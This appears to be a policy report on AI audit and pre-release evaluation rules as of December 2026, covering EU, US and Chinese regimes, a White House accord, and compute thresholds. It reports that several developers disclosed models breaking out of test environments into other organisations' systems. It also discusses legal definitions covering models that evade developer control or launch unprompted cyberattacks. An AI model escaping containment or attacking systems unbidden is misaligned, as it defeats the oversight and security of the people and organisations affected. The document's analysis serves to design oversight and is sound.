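# Technical Specifications for AI Audits and Pre-Release Evaluations

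## What audits and pre-release tests are, and what the law requires in December 2026

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer's own team checks whether the developer's claims, systems or practices meet a stated criterion. A pre-release evaluation is a structured test of an AI model before the public can use it. Lawmakers began to require one or the other in the early 2020s, first for narrow products such as hiring software and later for the large general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, known as frontier models. By December 2026, the European Union, China, New York City and several US states have adopted such rules. The rules use many of the same terms but otherwise have little in common. For example, some require a company to bring in an outsider, while others only require it to disclose whether it did.

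### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A *system* is the model together with everything the company builds around it, including standing instructions, tools the model can call, filters that screen requests and replies, and checks on who may hold an account. People use the two words interchangeably in ordinary speech, but a statute has to distinguish them. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and a filter in the finished product stops nearly every request for the recipe. Tests of the model will find a dangerous ability that rarely shows up in tests of the system. Both results are correct, so a law that says only that "the AI" must pass doesn't settle which one counts.

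An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Safeguards are measures meant to keep an ability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring and account checks. Testers find out what a model can do by giving it hard tasks and as much help as they can. They find out what it tends to do by watching whether it misbehaves when nobody has asked it to, for instance by entering a computer it has no permission to use. They test safeguards by attacking them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a guide to the EU's rulebook for large models, lists evaluation methods including standard benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model adds to what people can do.

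Unlike a test, an *audit* needs a criterion. An evaluation might show that a model solved 40 out of 100 tasks, but an auditor can judge whether that is acceptable only if someone has written down what acceptable means. An auditor may run evaluations, or may only read records and interview staff without testing the model.

A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer did what its own published rules promise, while an *adequacy assessment* checks whether those rules and the safeguards behind them are good enough. A company that promises a test every six months and runs it on schedule passes the compliance audit even if the test is too easy to reveal anything. The EU's Code of Practice has companies review their own rules on both counts, under the headings "adherence" and "adequacy", but a company's review of itself is not an audit in the sense used here.

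Developers do most of the testing, on their own models. They also hire outsiders, including two groups that Desai (2026) describes in *Schellman CEO*. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack methods, while assurance professionals, who come from fields such as financial reporting and data security, know how to examine internal controls and the evidence for them. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman and so has a commercial interest, thinks that AI audits need both groups and that neither background qualifies someone to judge every part of an AI system. Some products already combine the two kinds of work. The American accountants' institute and a certifier called AIUC now sell a standard data-security examination together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

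Governments also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, examines models before release under agreements with the companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists five such agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. The new agreements followed Anthropic's restricted release in April of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The resulting executive order, issued in June, set up only a voluntary scheme under which companies may offer the government early access.

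A *safety framework* is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. It sets out which dangers the company looks for, what it does when it finds one, and who inside the company decides. Frontier AI laws now centre on these frameworks. CSIS compared nine texts, including six US state bills, the EU Code and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that all nine require developers to write a framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's risks, and take measures against them. Not all nine require developers to let anyone outside the company check the result.

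*Conformity assessment*, a term from European product law, is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. For most of the AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside "notified body" is involved mainly for certain biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices that already needed one under older law.

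### What each regime demands

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Outsider" means an auditor or evaluator who does not work for the developer.

| Regime | Main duty | Must an outsider check? | Force and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Not under the Act; the Code of Practice calls for one, with exceptions | Binding since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The Code is voluntary |
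| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Conformity assessment before sale | For some systems only | Postponed to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report on each new frontier model; report incidents | No, but the developer discloses whether one did | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No, but the developer discloses whether one did | Signed December 2025; binding from 1 January 2027 |
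| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, plus an audit | Yes | Approved by mid-2026 |
| Virginia | None on developers: a study of independent verification organizations | No | No legal duty |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools | Yes | Enforced since July 2023 |
| China's generative AI rules | Safety tests and a filing before public launch | No; the provider may test for itself | Measures binding since August 2023; national test standard since November 2025 |
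| White House accord | Internal controls, internal checks, external audit, board oversight | Yes | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

The EU has the most demanding regime for frontier models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable models on the market) to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate its risks. Most of the detail on how to do this is in the Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code writes a Safety and Security Framework, runs evaluations, and decides whether the risk is acceptable using criteria it set and justified in advance. Before release, it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company that does not sign may show compliance in some other way.

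The EU AI Act does not require outside evaluation, as CSIS points out. The Code's appendix on evaluations calls for independent external evaluators, but it excuses a developer whose model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or who looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall.

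The Act's high-risk rules cover a different set of products. They apply based on how a system is used, such as to rank job applicants or decide on loans, however simple its underlying model. These duties were to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has postponed both dates, so guides printed before the change are out of date.

In the United States, frontier AI legislation has come from the states. According to CSIS, Illinois's SB 315 was the first of these state laws to require third-party audits. New York's RAISE Act originally included the requirement, but the signed text omitted it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. Both laws instead require developers to disclose whether they used a third party, as would a pending Massachusetts bill, S. 2630. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would require third-party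 audits but is not close to passing.

A duty to disclose is weaker than a duty to audit, but it is still useful because customers and journalists can question a developer that publicly answers "no" for model after model. California and New York also back their laws with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, so the laws probably work more through publicity and the risk of later lawsuits than through fines.

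Virginia has only studied independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government would license to assess AI developers. This imposes no obligations on developers.

The federal government also threatens all of the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. Congress has not done so.

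New York City and China have the only regimes in the table with numerical tests, so they deserve more attention than their narrow subjects might suggest. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. In China, providers of chatbots and similar public services test them against a national standard and file the results with the internet regulator.

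### The White House accord

The newest American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not a law. President Trump, who has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", signed it with six technology leaders on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which also has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and, in several cases, into other organisations' systems.

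The document is very short, a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it sets out four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They extend to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes.
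- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees to it that the company deals with them.

The design applies to AI models the arrangement that banks and other companies usually have, with operating controls, internal audit, external audit and a board committee.

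Nothing compels a signatory to follow the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On the same day, Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to get into them, even though the accord includes an external audit. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That possibility is a reason to read the wording closely now.

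The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. There is no penalty for missing these dates and, as Stan observes, no deadline for the auditors to finish.

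The deadlines come in a slightly odd order, because a company has to engage its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably audit against. This may matter less than it seems, since the first weeks of any audit are spent agreeing on its scope. But a company could meet every December deadline without yet having any standards for its auditor to use.

The accord and the December statement also describe the external auditor's job differently. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous, and the accord makes it part of the company's own controls, so an auditor who took it on would become part of what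 they audit. The wording is probably loose drafting by a press office, but it would be a problem in a statute.

Another gap in the accord, Desai complains, is that it asks for outside assessments but sets no qualifications for the assessor, no test of independence and no rule for conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore honour the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Without breaching the accord, one of them could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and publish a favourable report that customers mistake for a verdict on the whole system.

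Desai sells accredited audits, and her remedy, minimum qualifications and accreditation, would suit firms like hers. The gap is still real, and it extends beyond who does the work. The auditor must establish whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. This reads most naturally as a compliance audit, so a developer whose weak controls run exactly as designed would pass. Only the accord's clause about hacking comes close to describing an outcome, and it doesn't define "unintended". The four layers also don't specify how much of a model the auditor may inspect, or whether the check has to happen before release. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

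### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills or drafts that would replace voluntary commitments with law, but none has passed. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and place government evaluators inside the companies.

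The SAFE AI Act's sponsors present it as an answer to self-policing. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy promises "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work, and Beyer adds that the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text. They will need it, because outside review requires reviewers who know what to examine.

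### Seven questions for any audit requirement

A drafter has to answer seven questions to write a requirement that one party can carry out and another can check. The regimes above address only some of them.

1. What has to be tested? Laws name harms, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Testers need tasks that a model can succeed or fail at, and somebody has to get from one to the other.
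2. Which models does the duty cover, and at what moment does it apply? Most frontier laws use a coverage threshold, an amount of computing power, revenue or spending above which the duty begins. The moment matters as well, because a company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it.
3. What counts as passing? The criterion might be a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become obligatory. It might instead be a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Or it might be nothing more than the developer's own promises.
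4. What may the auditor see and do? Access ranges from sending questions to the finished product, as any customer can, to inspecting and altering the model's internals. An auditor with too little of it can miss a danger that is really there.
5. Who may be the auditor? This is where Desai's objections belong: competence, independence, and who pays.
6. What must the developer and the auditor write down, and who gets to read it? A report that only the board sees does different work from one that a regulator or the public can examine.
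7. What follows from the result? A bad finding might lead to a fix, a delay, a fine or a blocked release. It might also lead to nothing, and under a voluntary accord that is for the company to decide.

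## Turning a legal aim into a list of things to test

Suppose a law requires developers to show, before releasing an AI model, that it does not materially help anyone carry out a highly damaging cyberattack. Nobody could test a model directly against this requirement, because testers can't give the model to real attackers and measure the damage. Someone first has to decide who counts as "anyone", what the attacker already has, how much help is material, and which experiment would detect it. Each decision makes the requirement easier to test, but the tests then cover less of the original aim.

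### Six steps from aim to pass rule

The table illustrates one possible set of decisions for the cyberattack clause. Another drafter could reasonably make different ones.

| Step | The cyberattack clause |
|---|---|
| Legal aim | No model materially helps anyone carry out a highly damaging cyberattack |
| Harm scenario | Four criminals who can program, but have never attacked industrial equipment, try to black out a regional power grid for ransom |
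| Claim | With the product as sold, the group is not much likelier to succeed than with the search engines and hacking tools it already has |
| Measurable quantity | The share of the attack's steps that such people complete with the model, minus the share they complete without it |
| Test | Forty volunteers of similar skill, half of them with the model, spend a week attacking a replica of the grid's control network |
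| Pass rule | The model passes if the difference is below ten percentage points |

The choice of scenario leaves much of the aim untested. The clause covers everyone from a hostile intelligence service to a teenager with a grudge, but the scenario covers only four criminals. A model might do little for an intelligence service's best hackers except let them attack fifty targets at once, and this test would not detect that. Testers can write more scenarios, but each one needs its own volunteers and replica, so they will usually write only a few.

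The claim gives "materially" a meaning by naming a baseline, which is the tools the group already has. If the baseline includes last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little to the one before. Ten releases in a row could then pass even as the total help grows very large.

The fourth row no longer includes the word "damaging". An attack on a replica does no real damage. Whether a real one would cost ten million dollars or ten billion depends on how many utilities run the same equipment and how fast they can repair it, so the severity of the harm comes from the scenario and is a matter of judgement. The share of steps completed is also not the same as the chance of success, because a real attack can fail if a single step is missed.

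The test itself introduces errors. Volunteers have a week and no wish to hurt anyone, while real attackers may have months and a strong motive, so the model will tend to look safer than it is. Using a replica that nobody is defending has the opposite effect and makes the model look more dangerous. A cheaper test would drop the volunteers and have the model attack the replica by itself, but that would measure what the model can do alone rather than how much it helps a person. The pass rule then turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or a no, and with twenty people in each group, only a large difference can be distinguished from chance.

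A developer who runs this test honestly still learns about one kind of attacker, but would be wrong to report a pass as proof that the model satisfies the clause. A good requirement therefore obliges somebody to write down the rows between the clause and the test, so that critics can dispute them.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Careful drafting can settle some of these choices in advance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that preceded Trahan's revision, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, and it must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

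- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list shows a gap in the cyberattack clause, which as worded covers a model that helps someone carry out an attack but not one that breaks into a power company on its own initiative. The bill covers both cases, so unprompted attacks need their own test, in which testers give the model tools and an ordinary task and watch what it does.

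To count as catastrophic under the bill, damage must also come from a single incident. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each do $2 billion of damage, but none of them qualifies unless a court treats the whole campaign as one incident. The bill also excludes any fall in the value of shares, which might be a listed company's largest loss.

The bill largely defines the baseline but leaves it unclear whether other chatbots count. It excludes information that people can already find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer, and a series of models can't escape the rule because each is only slightly more capable than the last. But this exclusion applies to information, while the weapons clause covers *assistance* that is not publicly available, and a rival's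 chatbot is arguably publicly available. A tester setting up a comparison group needs to know whether its members may use other chatbots. The exclusion suggests that they may not, but a developer's lawyer could argue otherwise.

The standard for passing is much harder to test. The bill asks for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The sponsors' own guide, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, describes this as the benchmark for independent assessments. For one scenario, the harm that a model adds in a year is roughly

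N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of groups that attempt the attack, p₁ is their chance of success with the model, p₀ is their chance without it, and D is the damage from a success. Say that 20 groups try, that the model raises their chance from 1% to 3%, and that a success costs $2 billion. The added harm is then $800 million a year. The experiment with forty volunteers bears only on p₁ − p₀, and loosely at that. Nobody knows N. With 5 groups the answer is $200 million, and with 100 groups it is $4 billion. The model may also raise N, by tempting people who would otherwise not have tried. An assessor would have to repeat the sum for every other scenario, including those nobody has thought of, and find some way of adding deaths to dollars.

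The benefits, like the risks, have to be forecast, and the developer is best placed to make a flattering forecast. Comparing total benefits with total risk also has odd results. If two models are equally dangerous, the more popular one is more likely to pass. A model with $100 billion of benefits and $50 billion of expected harm passes even if a cheap filter would halve the harm, because the bill's definition compares the model's benefits with its risk without considering what another safeguard would achieve. A drafter could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

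No single test measures the balance of benefit and risk, so people use substitutes that each inform a different part of the calculation. Tests of the model's ability help estimate p₁, and studies with human volunteers help estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀. Attacks on the safeguards show how much of the model's ability a customer can access. For N and D, there is little evidence beyond incident records and expert judgement.

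The bill itself implicitly makes one of these substitutions. It requires each large developer's safety framework to identify "risk thresholds" for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. These are really capability thresholds, since they contain neither a probability nor an amount of damage. Engineers will therefore work from a document about what the model can do, even though the legal standard concerns risk.

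### How the EU's Code gets from a risk to an evaluation

European law uses the term "systemic risk" without specifying a number of victims. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter explain the term in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They write that the term centers on risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A harm that much weaker models can cause equally well would fall outside the definition, however serious.

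The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names four risks that every signatory has to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation (CSET, 2025). Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. The cyberattack clause falls under cyber offence, so a developer that has signed the Code can't decide that the subject is irrelevant to its model.

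The developer then writes risk scenarios. The Code covers this step in one sentence, which calls for scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail. A developer could meet that wording with a single paragraph. The Code's brevity here is surprising, because much of the legal aim is lost at this step.

In the next, more demanding stages, the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, from incident databases, published research and expert interviews. It runs state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended ones that might reveal something unexpected. It also builds on the scenarios to model the risk, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The stages overlap, and CSET stresses that the risk modelling should shape the evaluations.

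Suppose the attack on the grid has four stages, and the criminals have some chance of completing each one once they have completed those before it. They enter the office network (90%), find a flaw in the control equipment (5%), turn the flaw into a working attack (50%) and stay unnoticed long enough to use it (80%). Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of success of about 1.8%. A model that writes perfect phishing emails raises the first figure to 100%, but raises the overall chance only to 2%. A model that finds flaws half the time raises the overall chance to 18%. The testers should therefore spend their money on testing flaw-finding, and they would learn almost nothing about this scenario from a benchmark of phishing emails.

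The Code allows a developer to express the final estimate as a probability distribution, a range of percentages beside a range of euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Outsiders can compare a range with what later happens, which is hard to do with a word like "moderate".

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer compares its findings with tiers it has set itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they may also include risk estimates. The developer also adds a safety margin to account for problems such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. So the Code calls for an estimate of harm but, much like the American bill, lets the developer decide mostly on the basis of capabilities.

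CSET considers it a safeguard that developers set their tiers in advance, because they can't then loosen them as a release approaches. This seems only partly right, since the Code lets a company update its framework, including the tiers, as long as it logs how and why. Anyone who checks a framework should compare the dates in that log with the release dates.

### Do existing benchmarks fit the law?

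A developer that has worked out what to measure may hope to find an existing test. Most published tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Several research groups have checked how well these benchmarks match the law.

The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) derived technical requirements from the six ethical principles it identified in the preamble to the EU AI Act. It then attached benchmarks to the requirements, so that a developer can read its scores against the structure of the Act. The hierarchy is easy to follow, but it is as general as the principles it starts from. It also predates the Code by nine months, so it couldn't build on the Code's four specified risks. A regulator could learn little about the risk of blackouts from a good overall score.

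*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) instead started with the most widely used benchmarks and measured how much of the Code's list of capabilities and propensities they cover. The study describes a divide between regulators, who want broad evaluations of risk, and benchmark designers, who mostly measure performance. One of its examples is OlympicArena, a benchmark that tests flexible thinking at a high level but does not cover safety, robustness or harm to society.

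Coverage doesn't prove that a test is any good, though. Five hundred quiz questions about hacking terms would count as coverage of cyber offence, but they wouldn't show how much a model adds to what four criminals can do. A survey of well-known benchmarks also leaves out the tests that developers and governments keep private, which may be the better ones for dangerous abilities. A gap in the public benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that nobody is testing for the danger.

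New benchmarks test more directly for the risks named in the laws. In October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. It is the company's first benchmark from a partnership with the federal testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) goes beyond benchmarks. It covers products the EU classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. It breaks 11 requirements into 48 smaller ones and links them to 66 verification activities, which use evidence about the organisation as well as the technology. The paper gives assessors a list of things to check but deliberately leaves open what result would be good enough.

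Online compliance checkers can help companies with this, but they tend to be better at identifying which category a company falls into than at explaining what to do next. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) compared twelve of them. Nine covered the Act's transparency duties and six covered the duties of providers. Only three covered registration, and only three covered the assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

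### The model, the product or the company

The cyberattack clause refers to "a model", but a drafter could instead have the examiner assess the finished product or the company that makes it.

Testing the bare model, with its safeguards off, gives the most durable result. If the model can't help the four criminals, that result holds even if thieves copy the weights or a customer gets around the filters. But very capable models may well fail this test, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to exploit it or fix it. A law based only on this test could forbid useful products that have good safeguards.

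Testing the finished product shows what a customer can get out of it. But the result may no longer hold once the company changes a filter, and it doesn't apply to employees who use an unfiltered version.

An examiner can also look at the company's practices instead of the model, for example whether it tests each model, watches for misuse and acts on warnings. This is possible even when there is no good way to test the model itself, and it gives some evidence about models the company hasn't built yet. But a company can follow every procedure and still have a dangerous model.

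The Code combines the first two approaches. It applies to models, not systems, but developers following it should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it. A developer's report to the regulator must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model's full abilities drawn out. This comparison shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards working, and it is probably the most useful part of the Code for a drafter to copy.

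The FRONTIER Act focuses mainly on the company. Its licensed assessors, the independent verification organizations (IVOs), judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. But the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to test the models as well as review paperwork, and a reason to recommend every fix they can think of.

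### Following the rules and having good ones

An examination of the company can be a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment or both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the type depends on the developer's size. A "large" frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has substantially complied with its published framework and to describe any material deviations. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, also needs an adequacy assessment from an IVO, which reports at least every six months.

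Suppose a developer's framework promises: "Before each release we will run our cyber test suite, and if the model solves more than half the tasks, we will offer it only to vetted customers." A compliance auditor checks that the company ran the suite, reads the score and, if it was above half, looks at the customer list. An adequacy assessor has to find out whether the tasks are hard enough, whether half is a sensible threshold, and whether the vetting would stop a criminal with a front company. The compliance auditor can start from the last two rows of the table above, while the adequacy assessor has to start from the first.

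Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the two jobs to marking an essay. A professor can see at a glance that a student has written a complete answer to the question, but judging the argument takes real work. King thinks it is efficient to reserve that work for the biggest companies. The comparison makes the compliance audit sound a little more rigorous than it is, because the developer, unlike the student, writes much of the question it has to answer.

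An audit of compliance alone rewards vague promises, because a company that promises a specific test can fail the audit, while one that promises "appropriate testing" hardly can. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. A compliance audit of a large developer would be much more meaningful if those requirements call for measurable thresholds, as the Code does for its tiers, than if they only repeat the bill's headings.

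### Who fills in the detail

The legislature can set the scenarios, baselines and tests in the statute or leave the choice to one of several other parties. It has the most legitimacy, and everyone would face the same rule if it made the choice itself, but statutes are slow to change. King argues that technical criteria suited to today's models will become misguided or irrelevant, and that even the model may stop being the right thing to regulate. Fathom, an advocacy group that welcomed the FRONTIER Act, makes much the same case and praises the bill for not writing one testing method into law. This argument is persuasive for test methods but less so for the kind of harm, the kind of attacker and the baseline, which are political choices and don't go out of date when a new model appears.

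A regulator can move faster if it has the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed federal framework, points out that a testing requirement that runs through CAISI, the federal testing centre, binds only as far as the centre has the capacity to carry it out. It also notes that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessment could be quicker and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. The argument is sensible, but the centre is in poor shape for the work. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. There is a milder form of the same worry in Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI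 safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

The EU normally gives this work to standards bodies. Its product laws state only "essential requirements", and the European standards organisations (CEN-CENELEC for AI) write the technical detail. A company that follows the finished standard is presumed to comply with the law. This method brings in industry expertise and keeps numbers out of the statute, but it can be very slow. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying what that is. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that harmonised standards and benchmarks are supposed to define it. In April 2026 the standards bodies were still writing the standards, although the first high-risk duties were due to start that August. If the EU had not postponed those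 duties, companies would have been bound by them with no official way to show that they had complied.

By contrast, the experts appointed to write the Code's safety chapter finished it in nine months. They were quick partly because they left the hardest decisions, including what level of risk is acceptable, to the developers, so their speed alone doesn't show that codes are better than standards.

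Developers know their models best and can start at once, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test. CSET noted in 2025 that recent reviews had found that almost no company had defined acceptable levels of risk. In one of those reviews, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the detail to the auditor. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use and explaining how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate. King expects competition to raise quality, since no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a thorough verifier may well be slow, and the developer chooses whom to hire, so competition could just as easily favour the verifier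 with the least demanding plan. The power to revoke licences works against this if the Under Secretary's office has enough expertise to tell a weak plan from a strong one.

Splitting the work is probably best. For the cyberattack clause, the legislature could state whether the baseline includes other AI models and whether attacks by the model itself count. A regulator could publish a minimum set of scenarios and revise it every year, and licensed verifiers could compete over how to test them. The developer would supply the model, the records and its own results, and could add scenarios but not remove any.

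## Which models must be tested, and at what moment

Lawmakers must also decide which models need the cyberattack test. People publish thousands of AI models every year, and nearly all of them are far too weak to help anyone black out a power grid, so laws set a coverage threshold. The threshold is usually based on the computing power, or compute, used to train the model, and some laws also include the company's size.

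### Counting operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). American legislation usually sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois use this figure, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three laws have been enacted. The FRONTIER Act also uses 10²⁶.

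Anyone can estimate the compute for a language model with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

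Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text, a stage called pre-training. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The model attempts 3 million tasks 100 times each and writes 40,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 12 trillion tokens.

| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
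|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Learning from the attempts | 6 × 500 billion × 12 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing the attempts | 2 × 500 billion × 12 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10.8 × 10²⁵ |

The model exceeds the EU threshold in every row but crosses the American one only in the last. A developer who leaves out the compute used to generate the model's attempts can report 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations under the American rule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives expressly includes compute for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning. That probably covers the attempts, since reinforcement learning requires the model to make them. The definition doesn't mention training runs that the developer abandoned, or the compute that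 another model used to write the training text. A regulator would need to publish a rule on which compute to count.

The bill also counts the compute from the original training run toward a later developer's total. Read literally, this rule means that a start-up that fine-tunes an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations has trained a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning takes little compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by treating a developer who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute.

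### What compute gets right and what it misses

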